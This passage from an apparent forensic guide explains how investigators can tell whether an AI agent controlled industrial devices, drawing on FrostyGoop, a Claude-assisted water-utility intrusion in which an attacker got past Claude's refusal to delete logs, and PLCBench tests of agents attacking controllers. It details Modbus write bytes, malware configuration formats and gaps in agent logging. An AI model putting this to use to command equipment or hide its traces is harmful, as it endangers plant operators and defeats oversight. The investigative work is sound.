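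An investigator can also start from the certificate authority's records. If the authority issued a certificate for "pump-7" while the agent was working on a spreadsheet, and no engineer asked for it, the operator needs to explain the certificate even if the workspace contains no trace of it. Outsiders can make a similar search for certificates from public authorities. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 1,060 such certificates that relied on the leaked private keys. A company's internal authority usually doesn't publish a list of the certificates it issues, so the investigator needs the company's cooperation.

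An issuer's record doesn't show whether anyone used the certificate. It also can't show that somebody copied the private key, because the copy works with the same certificate as the original.

The broker's connection log can help with both. Mosquitto, a widely used open-source broker, normally logs each new connection with the time, network address, client identifier and any username. If "pump-7" usually connects from the pump house and one night connects from the agent's computer, somebody has probably copied or moved its key. Many OPC UA servers also save the certificates of clients they have refused, which can show that a program tried to connect and failed.

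The client chooses its own identifier, so the name in the broker's log may be false. Several containers can share one network address, so the address may not identify which one connected. If the agent and its operator share a login, the log won't show which of them used it. By default, Mosquitto doesn't log each message, so the log may show a connection but no command.

The broker's log is also less independent if it is stored on a machine that an agent runs on. In Zhan and colleagues' home testbed, the broker ran on the same desktop computer as one of the agents. An agent with enough permissions on such a computer could alter the log, and the original record would be lost unless the broker had sent a copy elsewhere.

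### Decoy credentials

The operator can also plant a credential that nobody has a reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes such decoys, called honeytokens, and notes that they keep working after a theft because using a stolen one can reveal the thief's systems. For device control, an operator might add a broker login for an invented device called "boiler-room" to the agent's configuration file. The account would have no access to real equipment, and the broker would raise an alarm if anyone logged in with it. A different decoy in each workspace would show which workspace the login came from, much as the unique markers did in the skills study.

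*System Password Security* (2025) describes a related method, honeywords, that protects a server's list of passwords. The server stores each user's real password among several decoys, all scrambled, and a separate computer records which one is real. Someone who steals and cracks the list can't tell which password is real, and logging in with a decoy triggers an alarm. On a broker, this could reveal that somebody had copied its password file.

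In an agent's workspace, trying a decoy login is not always a violation of policy, although *PHANTOM* treats any interaction with a decoy as an unambiguous one. An agent told to find out why a device is offline might reasonably try every login in the configuration file, and a secret scanner with live verification would set off the same alarm. The operator would need to know what task the agent had at the time and whether anyone was running a scan. Even then, the alarm shows only that someone tried a login, and the agent may never have controlled a device.

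An unused decoy is even weaker evidence, because an agent that already has a working key has no need to try another. Decoys can also be easy to spot. *PHANTOM* gives the example of an Amazon credential that is valid in form, but a skilled attacker would recognise it as a decoy from its default region and generic username. Real credentials match the organisation that uses them, so a login for "boiler-room" would look odd in a building with no boiler.

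## Configuration files and register maps

A program that can reach a controller, and log in if required, still needs the details of the command to send. Over Modbus, it needs the device's network address, the number of the register to change and a suitable value for that register. Over MQTT, it needs a topic and a message that the device accepts, such as "ON" for a lamp. These details differ between installations, so a client library doesn't supply them. They are usually in a configuration file, a notes file or the program's own code, and an investigator who finds them can often tell which equipment the program was meant for.

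### What a register map contains

A register map lists a device's registers and explains what each one does. *Read the factory temperature*, the documentation of an open-source tool server that connects AI agents to Modbus devices, includes a short map for an example device:

| Name | Location | Format | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature | Holding register 0 | Decimal number in °C, scaled by 0.1 | Read |
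| motor_speed | Holding register 4 | Whole number in revolutions per minute | Read and write |
| pump_on | Coil 0 | On or off | Read and write |

The same file gives the device's network address and port. An investigator with the file could tell, without the vendor's manual, that a script writing 1,500 to register 4 sets a motor's speed.

Many programs identify registers only by number, and one register can have two numbers. Manuals often number holding registers from 40001, while addresses in Modbus messages start at 0, so "register 40005" in one file and "address 4" in another can be the same register. A search for only one of these numbers may miss references to the register that use the other.

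The hardest thing to learn about a device is often which values matter. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Sending the command was easy, but the intruder had to know which valve positions would do the damage. A file that records what each valve position does therefore suggests that its writer studied the machine, although a maintenance engineer might keep the same notes.

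Some programs have no separate configuration file because their developers put the details in the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets Water Infrastructure Systems* describes malware with built-in references to desalination plants, a restriction to Israeli network addresses, and fixed values for chlorine dosing and pressure. An investigator would have to examine the program itself to find these details.

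ZionSiphon also tries to add its chlorine and pressure values to the configuration files of the plant's own software. A program that succeeds at this could change a physical process without sending a protocol message, so an investigator should also compare existing configuration files with backups. The analysed sample would probably not have reached this step, because an error in its country check makes it delete itself.

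### FrostyGoop's target file

In January 2024, attackers disrupted the heating supply to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, during sub-zero temperatures. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara of the industrial security company Dragos report in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (2024) that the attackers sent Modbus commands to ENCO heating controllers, which then gave false measurements. Repairs took almost two days. Dragos concluded that the attackers had used FrostyGoop, a Windows program that the company found and named in April 2024.

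FrostyGoop uses an open-source Modbus library written in Go. It can read holding registers, write to one register or write to several. The operator supplies the target and the commands when starting the program, either on the command line or in a JSON file with these main fields:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Iplist | Network addresses of the target devices |
| Code | 3 to read, 6 to write one register, 16 to write several |
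| Address | Register number |
| Count | Number of registers to read or write |
| Value | Number to write |

A task with code 6, address 40 and value 1,500 would write 1,500 to register 40. A second JSON file can schedule the commands. Nozomi Networks (2024), a security company that analysed FrostyGoop, reports that this file's fields include a start time, a running time and the wait between commands. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that different configuration files let FrostyGoop target different devices. Two computers could therefore hold identical copies of the program aimed at different devices, and only the configuration files or the command history would show the difference.

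*FrostyGoop's Zoom-In*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, explains why the JSON file identifies FrostyGoop better than the library does. Any Go programmer can use the library, but it can't read instructions from a JSON file by itself, so FrostyGoop's developers had to add that feature and choose the field names and structure. Unit 42 therefore calls the JSON input a "strong identifier" for the malware. The library names are also less dependable because some samples don't contain them as readable text.

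The detection rule that Nozomi Networks published also requires more than the library's name. To match, a file must be a Windows program under 10 megabytes, built with Go, that contains either the library's name or the name of FrostyGoop's own function for writing several registers. It must also contain at least two of four function names from the code that handles tasks and target addresses.

These exact names would be of little use against an agent that writes its own script, because the agent would probably choose different names and a different file format. The script would still need an address, a register and a value, so an investigator can search for files that contain these together, for example a network address near the port number 502 and a list of register numbers. This search would also find ordinary monitoring software, and none of the FrostyGoop analyses tests how accurate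 the search would be.

### What the surviving files show

Researchers found one FrostyGoop configuration file, task_test.json, on VirusTotal, a public service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The file contains only read commands, so it could not have caused the heating failure by itself. It lists four register numbers without descriptions. The network address in the file belonged to an ENCO controller in Romania, not Ukraine.

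Unit 42 identified the controller from internet scan data, which showed 32 exposed ENCO devices, all in Romania or Ukraine. An investigator can't look up a private address such as 10.0.0.3 this way, because many networks use the same private addresses. The investigator would need the operator's own equipment list to find which device had that address at the time.

A configuration file that lists only register reads may belong to a monitoring program, but it can also be preparation for later commands. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a 2026 warning from US agencies that attackers had disguised malware for Siemens controllers as monitoring tools. An investigator should therefore check whether the program can also write to registers, as FrostyGoop can, even if its only configuration file lists just reads.

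FrostyGoop can also save its results in a JSON log. Graham and colleagues describe output that includes the time, the target's address, the register, how long the device took to respond, and a plus or minus sign for whether the command succeeded. This log records an exchange with a device, which the configuration file does not.

Unit 42 also found a program called go-encrypt.exe, which first appeared on VirusTotal on the same day as task_test.json. It encrypts a JSON file with AES, a standard encryption method, and saves the 32-byte key in a separate file named "key". An investigator with both the encrypted file and the key can recover the targets and commands. Without the key, searching the encrypted file for field names or network addresses would find nothing. Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers used this program, but it would have let them conceal their target files.

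Antivirus vendors did not detect FrostyGoop as malicious when Dragos discovered it, according to Graham and colleagues. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* says only that "most" vendors did not. Samples had been on VirusTotal since October 2023, about six months before the discovery. Disguise probably doesn't explain the missed detections. Forescout, another security company, found no obfuscation or attempt to evade analysis, although Unit 42 describes a check for debuggers. A clean antivirus scan is therefore weak evidence that a computer holds no program for controlling devices, especially if the program only sends standard commands.

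### Malware or an ordinary utility

Forescout disputed that FrostyGoop was new, calling its techniques "far from unique". Politically motivated hackers had already attacked industrial equipment with their own scripts and Metasploit, a widely available attack toolkit. Forescout also found it hard to connect the public samples to the Ukrainian attack, which involved replacing the controllers' firmware with an older version, something FrostyGoop can't do. The attack may also have affected fewer homes, for less time, than the media reported.

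Forescout compares FrostyGoop with other attack tools, but the objection also applies to ordinary Modbus software. Pymodbus can send the same three commands, and an engineer might reasonably keep a JSON file of controllers and registers for testing. The program and the file format may not show whether the user had permission.

People asked Dragos why it called FrostyGoop malware but did not use the term for other offensive research on Modbus. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) lists the company's three requirements: the software must be able to work with industrial equipment, be able to cause harm there, and have been designed with malicious intent. Evidence of intent can include who developed the software, where it was installed and whom it was used against.

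Wylie applies these requirements to a program that Dragos calls IoT Exploit Tool. The program contains about 175 ready-made attacks on industrial products and at least partly supports 19 industrial protocols. Dragos found no record of anyone using it, and many of its suspicious features could also help a team test its own defences. Dragos concluded that the program was probably a security-testing tool.

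As with libraries and credentials, the operator's permission matters more than the program's original purpose. The file's date and the project's version history can help show whether an agent created a register map during an unrelated task. However, an agent that controls the workspace may be able to change both.

An investigator must also search the right computer. Graham and colleagues report that the Modbus commands in Lviv came directly from the attackers' machines, so the energy company's computers may never have held FrostyGoop or its target file. An agent's configuration could similarly be on a separate tool server.

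### When a tool server holds the configuration

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory that places wooden blocks on plates, inspects them and sends them for delivery. Each part of the factory has an OPC UA server whose methods are commands such as moving a plate or inserting a block. An MCP server presents these methods to an agent as tools.

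Only the MCP server holds the OPC UA address and the exact form of each method. The agent receives each tool's name, description and schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. To move a plate, for example, the agent chooses the tool and supplies inputs including a direction and a plate number. The MCP server turns this into an OPC UA call and sends it to the correct address.

The researchers tested three arrangements of agents on nine production tasks, running each task ten times. The two most successful arrangements completed the order in 93% of runs on average. The agents could therefore operate the simulated production line without having a device address. The researchers did not test the design on physical equipment.

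These agents' own files contain no OPC UA address, so they don't show where commands go, but an agent's prompt can show what it is able to operate. In one arrangement, a single agent controlled the whole factory, and its prompt contained the complete layout, the available tools and the steps for making a product.

The list of tools may change during a session. Köhle and colleagues' system removes tools that can't work in the factory's current state, so a copy of the list taken after an incident may lack a tool the agent used a minute earlier. The settings behind a tool can also change. An engineer can replace a factory module by updating only its MCP server, so an investigator needs the server's settings from the time of the incident.

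Even a saved tool result may not show that anything moved. Two of the tasks include a deliberately faulty method that reports success without having any physical effect. An investigator who relied on those results would wrongly conclude that the factory had placed a block or moved a plate.

Similar tool servers exist for real Modbus equipment. *Modbus MCP Server*, the documentation of another open-source program, explains how to store a device's address in environment variables or a .env file. An owner with several devices can name them in a devices.json file, using names such as "Boiler" and "Valve". The agent can then refer to "Boiler" without receiving the boiler's address. The server described in *Read the factory temperature* also stores the register map, so an agent can set "motor_speed" without knowing the register number.

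The search should start with the agent's MCP configuration, which lists the tool servers it can use. The investigator should then examine each server's settings, environment variables and installed files, along with any container it runs in. By default, *Modbus MCP Server* listens on localhost, so its settings may be only a few folders away from the agent's project. If the tool server is on another machine, a complete copy of the agent's disk won't include the server's settings.

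An empty device list doesn't show that a tool server is harmless, because both Modbus servers also accept requests that give an unlisted device's network address and register number. The address may then be saved only in the agent's conversation history or the server's log, if either exists.

Finding a tool server also doesn't prove that the agent used it. The developer of the server in *Read the factory temperature* warns that it has no authentication, and by default it accepts connections from other machines that can reach it. Another program on the network could have sent the command, so the investigator needs a record that links the command to the agent.

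### How reliable a register map is

A register map that contains a real device's address is much more specific evidence than an installed library, because an entry for "pump_on" at a known controller identifies one piece of equipment and one action. It still doesn't show that anyone sent the command, since someone may have copied the map from a manual, written it for an approved project or never used it.

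The address may also belong to a simulator, as in the ICSSPulse tests. The server described in *Read the factory temperature* comes with a simulated motor, pump and valve, and a configuration file for them could look almost the same as one for real equipment.

MQTT settings need similar care, because many programs use MQTT only to exchange messages. Köhle and colleagues' agents use MQTT command topics to give each other tasks, but the factory receives its commands over OPC UA. Wylie describes malware called IOControl that uses MQTT to contact its attackers' server, not to control industrial devices. A broker address and a topic containing the word "command" are therefore weak evidence until the investigator knows what receives the messages.

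Failing to find a register map is also weak evidence that the agent had no control of a device. The map may be encrypted, or the agent may have read it in a manual or received it in a prompt without saving a separate file. An unsaved map would be in the agent's context, the text the model can use at that moment, and might disappear when the session ends. Saved conversation history could preserve it, but long-running agents may remove older material to save space.

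The agent may not need a register map, since it can work out what registers do by changing values and watching the result. In *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents given a controller's address but no register map changed a value linked to the physical process in 137 of 240 attempts.

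## Scripts the agent wrote

A script that uses a register map contains the commands, their order and the conditions for sending them. An investigator should read the script without running it, because running it might send the commands again.

### Reading a script for device control

Most of a script usually has nothing to do with the device. It opens files, checks for errors and formats text. The quickest approach is to find the places where data leaves the program and work backwards from them. In Python, the function names often help to separate reading from writing:

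| Library or channel | Usually only reads | Can change the device |
|---|---|---|
| pymodbus | read_holding_registers | write_register, write_coil |
| asyncua (OPC UA) | read_value | write_value, call_method |
| paho-mqtt | subscribe | publish, depending on the topic and message |
| pyserial | write, if the text is a query | write, if the text is a command |
| Web request to a home hub | GET | POST |

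With pyserial, the function name "write" doesn't show whether a script is controlling a device. Many instruments report a reading only after the computer sends a query, so a script uses "write" both to ask for a temperature and to change one. A script can also send data indirectly, for example by starting another program like mosquitto_pub or by editing a settings file that the plant's control software reads.

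The next step is to trace each value back to its origin, which programmers call backward slicing. If a script writes a number to register 40, the number may be written in that line or come from a calculation, a settings file or the reply to a web request. If it comes from outside the script, the investigator can tell from the code that the script would send a number, but not which one. The investigator should also check that the script calls the function that writes the number, and that no test setting, such as "dry_run = True", prevents the write.

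Suppose a greenhouse heater's controller holds the air temperature in register 0 and the set point in register 10, both in tenths of a degree. A logging script connects to the controller, reads register 0 once a minute, divides the number by ten and adds the result to temperatures.csv. Its only outputs are the read request and the new line in the file, and neither affects the heater.

A thermostat script does all of this and has two extra lines. If the temperature is below 18 degrees, it writes 210 to register 10, which sets the heater's target to 21.0 degrees. The investigator traces back from the write and finds that 210 is fixed in the code but the condition depends on the reading from register 0, so the script uses a sensor to decide when to act. Both scripts have the same library, address, port and one-minute loop, so only the extra lines distinguish them. If the script took the number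 from a file called target.txt instead, the investigator would need to know what that file contained when the script read it.

The values a script sends to a device matter as much as the function that sends them. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees programmed robot dogs, one team with help from the company's AI model, Claude. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot before it hit anything. An investigator could calculate the distance from the command but would need to know the room's layout to see the danger.

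### Loops, schedules and feedback

A loop with a pause in it, such as "repeat every 60 seconds", suggests continuing control or monitoring. A script without a loop may still run every hour, because its schedule can be stored outside the script. On Linux, the schedule is often in a table for cron, the standard scheduling program.

An agent's schedule may be plain text instead of code. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. They installed it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. When they asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job in its own cron folder and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a text file of tasks that the agent carries out periodically. A line in that file such as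 "check the greenhouse and warm it if needed" could make the agent run a script repeatedly, and a search for scheduled jobs would miss that line.

Feedback from sensors can also pass through the model. An agent might run one script to read the temperature, look at the output, and then run another script to write a new set point. If the model chose the new set point because the temperature was below 18 degrees, neither script would contain that condition. To find it, the investigator has to read the part of the conversation that falls between the two commands.

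### How much code device control takes

A script's length is weak evidence of whether an agent is controlling a device. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of an earlier robot-dog experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model worked alone, except that a researcher connected a laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model connected to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It also wrote a program for steering the robot by hand, tracked the robot's position and detected a beach ball.

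| Who did the work | Total lines of code | Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 1,136 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 10,309 | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 1,045 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

A detector that flagged any project with more than 5,000 lines would have caught the team with Claude and missed the model working alone. The team had more code partly because its members tried several approaches in parallel, each with their own copy of Claude, and took on side projects such as a controller that accepted instructions in plain English. All three totals also cover several tasks. The greenhouse thermostat needs only two more lines than the logging script.

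Opus 4.7 failed the final task, fetching the ball autonomously. It could position the robot behind the ball to knock it back, but it controlled the movement poorly. Both human teams had also failed to automate this, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. The model also chose an outdated method for detecting objects, which probably explains why one trial of that task took much longer than the others.

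This failure is weak evidence that an agent could not control a pump or heater. Knocking a ball towards a target requires quick corrections as the ball rolls off course. A script can change a pump's or heater's set point by sending one number, and the device's controller then makes the corrections itself. The model's developer ran three trials with one kind of robot, and the tasks did not include designing the low-level control of the robot's legs.

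### The scripts from a Mexican water utility

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. An unidentified attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. One script was more than 16 times as long as Opus 4.7's code, but as far as investigators could tell, it reached no physical equipment. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered the material and asked Dragos to assess the danger to industrial equipment.

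Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. The central tool was a 17,000-line Python framework that Claude wrote in full and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules used publicly known techniques for tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords, reading databases and moving between computers. Dragos' list of these tasks includes no industrial protocol, so someone who read only the framework would recognise a tool for breaking into office networks but might find no sign of interest in pumps.

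The industrial part of the intrusion began when Claude surveyed the network and found a server running vNode, a gateway between industrial equipment and office systems. Staff can monitor and control equipment through its web page. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes that nobody had explicitly told the AI to look for industrial systems. Claude recognised the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected the page. It then studied the vendor's documentation and compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords.

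SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude directed two rounds of automated login attempts. All failed, and the attacker then stole data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had accessed the control systems. The traces that pointed to industrial equipment were a web login page and some password lists, so a search for Modbus libraries or register maps could have missed them.

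A human directed this work. According to SecurityWeek, Claude revised the framework in response to the attacker's feedback, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the campaign compromised several organisations by manual hacking. Dragos said it was not seeing autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems at the time. The attacker was hiding from the utility, but Claude was doing what its user wanted, so this is not an example of an agent deceiving its own operator. The case does show how much scripts can reveal about an operation's aims.

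The investigators also had unusually good evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Gambit found extensive Claude conversations about the campaign in publicly available material. An operator who searches an agent's own workspace might have similar access to scripts and conversations, but a victim who could examine only the computers the attacker broke into might have much less.

### Rewriting and file fingerprints

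Claude kept changing the framework during the intrusion, adding functions and fixing failures. Within two days, a separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to one that Dragos calls production-grade. Such rapid changes make it harder to detect malware by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Security companies share lists of hashes from known malware, and a scanner checks each file's hash against them, but a changed file has a different hash and no longer matches.

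Any change to a script alters its fingerprint, as with an edited copy of a library, so a script edited after it was listed will no longer match the list. An agent's script may also be new, so that even its first version isn't on any list. Frequent changes are normal in legitimate work too. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and counted 3,548 requested file changes, or about 79 per session, nearly all of which succeeded.

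Dragos does not report how many versions of the framework existed or how many a fingerprint list would have missed, so the size of the effect is unknown. The general weakness of such lists is familiar. Pahl (2025), in *The Four Types of OT Threat Detection in The Dragos Platform*, describes indicators of compromise as the fingerprints of an attack that has already begun, and says unusual behaviour can reveal intent earlier.

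In a device-control script, the target's address, the register and the write command are likely to change less often than the rest of the code. Searching for all three together should therefore find rewritten scripts more reliably than matching fingerprints, although obfuscation can defeat the search. Exact fingerprints are still useful for finding identical copies. If a script in the agent's workspace has the same fingerprint as a file in last week's backup, the two files are almost certainly identical.

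### Earlier versions and deleted drafts

Frequent rewriting can also help an investigator, because the surviving versions show how a script developed. If Monday's version only logs the greenhouse temperature and Wednesday's version also writes to register 10, the investigator can look for what the operator asked the agent to do in between.

Many programming projects use Git, which saves a version of the files whenever someone makes a commit. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed 1,996,558 tool calls by coding agents and found that the last calls before an agent's reply were most often Git or GitHub commands that saved or uploaded the work. A version history is therefore common in an agent's project. Whoever makes a commit can set its author and date, so neither proves who wrote a script or when. Git also keeps a local log of earlier positions in the history. An investigator can use it to find commits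 that someone has removed from view, usually for at least 30 days unless someone clears the log too.

Git saves only the files that someone has added to it, but some agents also keep their own copies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes a checkpoint for each prompt so that a user can return the files to an earlier state. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. The copies cover changes made with Claude Code's editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most changes made by helper agents.

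A draft of a script can be missing for an innocent reason. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a user returns to an earlier checkpoint, Claude Code deletes the files it has created since then. The conversation remains, so it may still contain the text of a deleted script.

Conversation transcripts are often the best source of old drafts. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcripts record the content of each file operation, which lets an investigator rebuild earlier versions of a file. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index. Rebuilding files from transcripts misses changes made outside the agent's tools, such as edits the agent's owner makes in a text editor.

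A transcript may describe a file that never existed. Khan and K S found that 40 of the 3,548 requested changes (1.1%) never succeeded, so an investigator should check the recorded result as well as the request. They also found that a tool that reads only 2 MiB (roughly two million characters) of each transcript would miss 48.1% of the transcript data. When one session reused a file from another, the median gap was 8.8 days. A script that opened a valve today may therefore have come from a session more than a week ago, and a search of only today's transcript would miss that session.

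Python can leave another trace of a deleted script. When a program imports a Python file, the interpreter usually saves a compiled copy in a folder called \_\_pycache\_\_. The copy can outlast the original, and it contains function names, fixed values and the original's modification time. Python doesn't normally save a compiled copy of a script that is run directly.

### Commands that never became a script

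An agent can send a device command without saving a script if it passes a few lines of code straight to the Python interpreter. Running code this way is ordinary behaviour for a coding agent. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that agents with a direct Python tool used it fairly evenly throughout their tasks, as part of routine work.

The shell's command history is less useful for tracing an agent's actions than a person's. Bash, a common Linux shell, normally uses a file called .bash_history to save the commands a person types. It doesn't save commands that another program passes to it, which is how many agents run commands. For example, the agent software described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) passes each command directly to a shell and doesn't track which files the command changed. So an empty .bash_history on an agent's computer is weak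 evidence that someone deleted the history.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) measured a similar gap with llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer. On Linux, the researchers recovered every command from the shell history, including any prompts the commands contained. When they typed prompts into the program's interactive mode, they recovered none from the disk. Python's interactive prompt, by contrast, normally saves what a person types to a history file on exit, but it doesn't save code that arrives as part of a command.

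An agent's conversation transcript usually contains each command and its output. Some interpreter tools keep variables between calls, so the code for a single device command may be spread across the transcript. The agent might store the controller's address in one call, calculate a new set point several calls later, and send it in a later one. An investigator has to put these pieces back in order before tracing the values.

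Someone may also try to delete the history. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker in the Mexican campaign told Claude to delete all logs and disable command history. Claude at first objected that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", according to a transcript quoted by Claims Journal. The attacker later got past its refusals with a detailed set of instructions. Investigators found the request to delete the evidence in the saved conversation.

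According to Gruber and Hilgert, a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's log but not in its transcript can suggest that someone altered the transcript. Investigators have to compare the two quickly, because OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it next starts. If nobody saved the transcript, the script's code may exist only in the interpreter's memory. Once the interpreter exits, investigators have to rely on records of what the script did.

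## When the agent writes its own protocol code

An agent can command a Modbus device without pymodbus or any other client library. The request that changes one register is 12 bytes long, and the rules for building it are public. The absence of a Modbus library is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not control a Modbus device. Protocols that require a session, a signature or a certificate take more code, which gives an investigator more to find.

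### The 12 bytes of a Modbus write

A Modbus message sent over a network begins with a 7-byte header. An internet draft by Dube lists the header's four fields: a transaction number, a protocol number, a length and a unit number. After the header come the function code, the register's address and the new value. To write 1,500 to register 40, a program could send these bytes (in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use for raw data):

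| Position | Field | Meaning here | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Transaction number | Request 1 | 00 01 |
| 3–4 | Protocol number | Modbus | 00 00 |
| 5–6 | Length | 6 more bytes follow | 00 06 |
| 7 | Unit number | Device 1 | 01 |
| 8 | Function code | Write one register | 06 |
| 9–10 | Address | Register 40 | 00 28 |
| 11–12 | Value | 1,500 | 05 DC |

Each two-byte number starts with its high byte, so 1,500 becomes 05 DC, or 5 × 256 + 220. The protocol number is always 0. The unit number matters mainly when a gateway has several devices behind it. According to Nanotec's *PD6-E/-EB Modbus TCP Online Manual*, the controller copies the transaction number into its reply, so a client that increases the number with each request can match every reply to its request.

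Python can build and send this message with two modules from its standard library. The struct module turns numbers into bytes, and socket opens a connection and sends them. Both come with Python, so neither adds a line to requirements.txt or a folder to site-packages. An investigator who lists the modules loaded in the running process will find both, but almost any Python program that uses a network loads them too.

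A request to read registers looks almost the same as the write in the table. Ozeki's *Modbus TCP*, a page from a software company, gives an example that reads three registers: 00 01 00 00 00 06 15 03 00 6B 00 03. It has the same length and first six bytes as the write, but its eighth byte is 03 instead of 06, which makes it a read. Ozeki's explanation wrongly gives the unit number as 17. The seventh byte holds the unit number, and hexadecimal 15 is 21. An investigator should decode the bytes in a script rather than rely on its comments, because a programmer or a language model can make the same mistake.

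### What self-written code still contains

Code that builds Modbus messages needs some of the same details whoever writes it. Each of them also has ordinary explanations:

| Trace | Why the code needs it | Why a match may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Port 502 | Modbus devices normally listen there | 502 is also a common web error code |
| Network address | The program has to reach the device | Scripts also contain addresses of printers, databases and routers |
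| Constants such as 0 and 6 | They fill the header and the function code | Small numbers appear in nearly every program |
| The order and size of the fields | The device rejects or misreads any other layout | Programs that read images, audio or GPS data also pack bytes |
| Sending a request and waiting for a reply | The client usually checks the result | Most network programs do this |

The field layout is the most specific of these. A Python script that uses struct defines the layout in a short format string, which for this message stands for three two-byte numbers, two single bytes and two more two-byte numbers. Few other formats have the same sequence. If a script instead stores the whole message as ready-made bytes, the third to sixth bytes of a single-register write will be 00 00 00 06. Many read requests share those four bytes, so the search has to include the function code. It should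 also cover code 16, which writes several registers and produces a longer message.

How the script handles the reply is further evidence. A device that accepts a single-register write normally returns an exact copy of the request. If it rejects the write, it adds 128 to the function code and returns 134. A script that compares the reply with what it sent, or checks for 134, was probably written for Modbus. A write can succeed even if the script ignores the reply, so the absence of these checks doesn't rule out Modbus.

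Variable names can make the search much easier. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) abbreviates the header's name to MBAP, and a programmer who follows the guide may name a variable "mbap" or "unit_id". The device doesn't receive these names, so the code works equally well without them. The device's address and the register number are harder to leave out of the code, although a script can read both from elsewhere.

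The port can also differ from the protocol's standard one. In a side experiment, PLCBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, moved a simulated controller's Modbus service from port 502 to port 1502. Agents found the service in four of five runs and read data in three. Five runs are too few to measure how much the change slowed the agents, but a detector that looks only for port 502 would have missed every successful connection.

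A search for several of these traces together would flag an unknown number of innocent scripts. A match also can't show that an agent was trying to avoid a library. An agent may write its own Modbus code because the computer has no internet access, because the installed library is broken, or because adding a dependency seems unnecessary for sending 12 bytes.

### Protocols that need more than one message

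Modbus needs almost no preparation. The client opens a connection and can send a write immediately. Other protocols require the client to introduce itself, agree on settings or prove its identity first:

| Protocol | What has to happen before a write | What self-written code needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus TCP | A network connection | Nothing |
| MQTT | A connection message, with a login if the broker requires one | The letters "MQTT", a client identifier and a topic |
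| S7comm (Siemens) | Two further set-up exchanges | The controller's position in its rack and a maximum message size |
| ADS (Beckhoff) | A route, which is an entry that tells the controller how to reach the client | Identifiers for both client and controller |
| OPC UA | A secure channel and a session, often with certificates | Security settings, names of objects and usually a certificate and key |

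MQTT is still fairly easy to write by hand. Its connection message has to contain the protocol's name in plain letters, so a text search can match it, but "MQTT" also appears in a lot of ordinary software.

Python's standard library can set up TLS, so a script that already builds Modbus or MQTT messages needs only a few more lines to send them over an encrypted connection. If the connection also requires a client certificate, the certificate and its private key are more useful to an investigator than the extra lines.

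OPC UA takes much more work, because the client has to keep track of a channel, a session and the numbers that link its messages, and also sign messages when security is switched on. Python's standard library can't produce the signatures OPC UA uses, so the agent would need a cryptography package, a separate program or a lot of its own code. A cryptography package is weak evidence because many web programs install one. Several hundred lines of code for opening secure channels, together with a certificate that a factory server trusts, are much harder to explain on a computer used for spreadsheets.

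An agent can still avoid most of this work by using a program that already implements the protocol, such as a tool server or the vendor's engineering software.

### How agents handled four controller protocols

PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, tests whether agents can use unfamiliar controllers to cause harm. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes: a water tank, a heater, a tank that had to be full and hot, and a set of four linked tanks. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds, but not the protocol, the register map or the controller's program.

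The agents could run Python and shell commands, and the sandbox already contained public libraries for all four protocols. The researchers tested five models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model attempted every combination of controller and process three times, with up to 100 actions and one hour per attempt. This gave 240 attempts, or 60 per controller:

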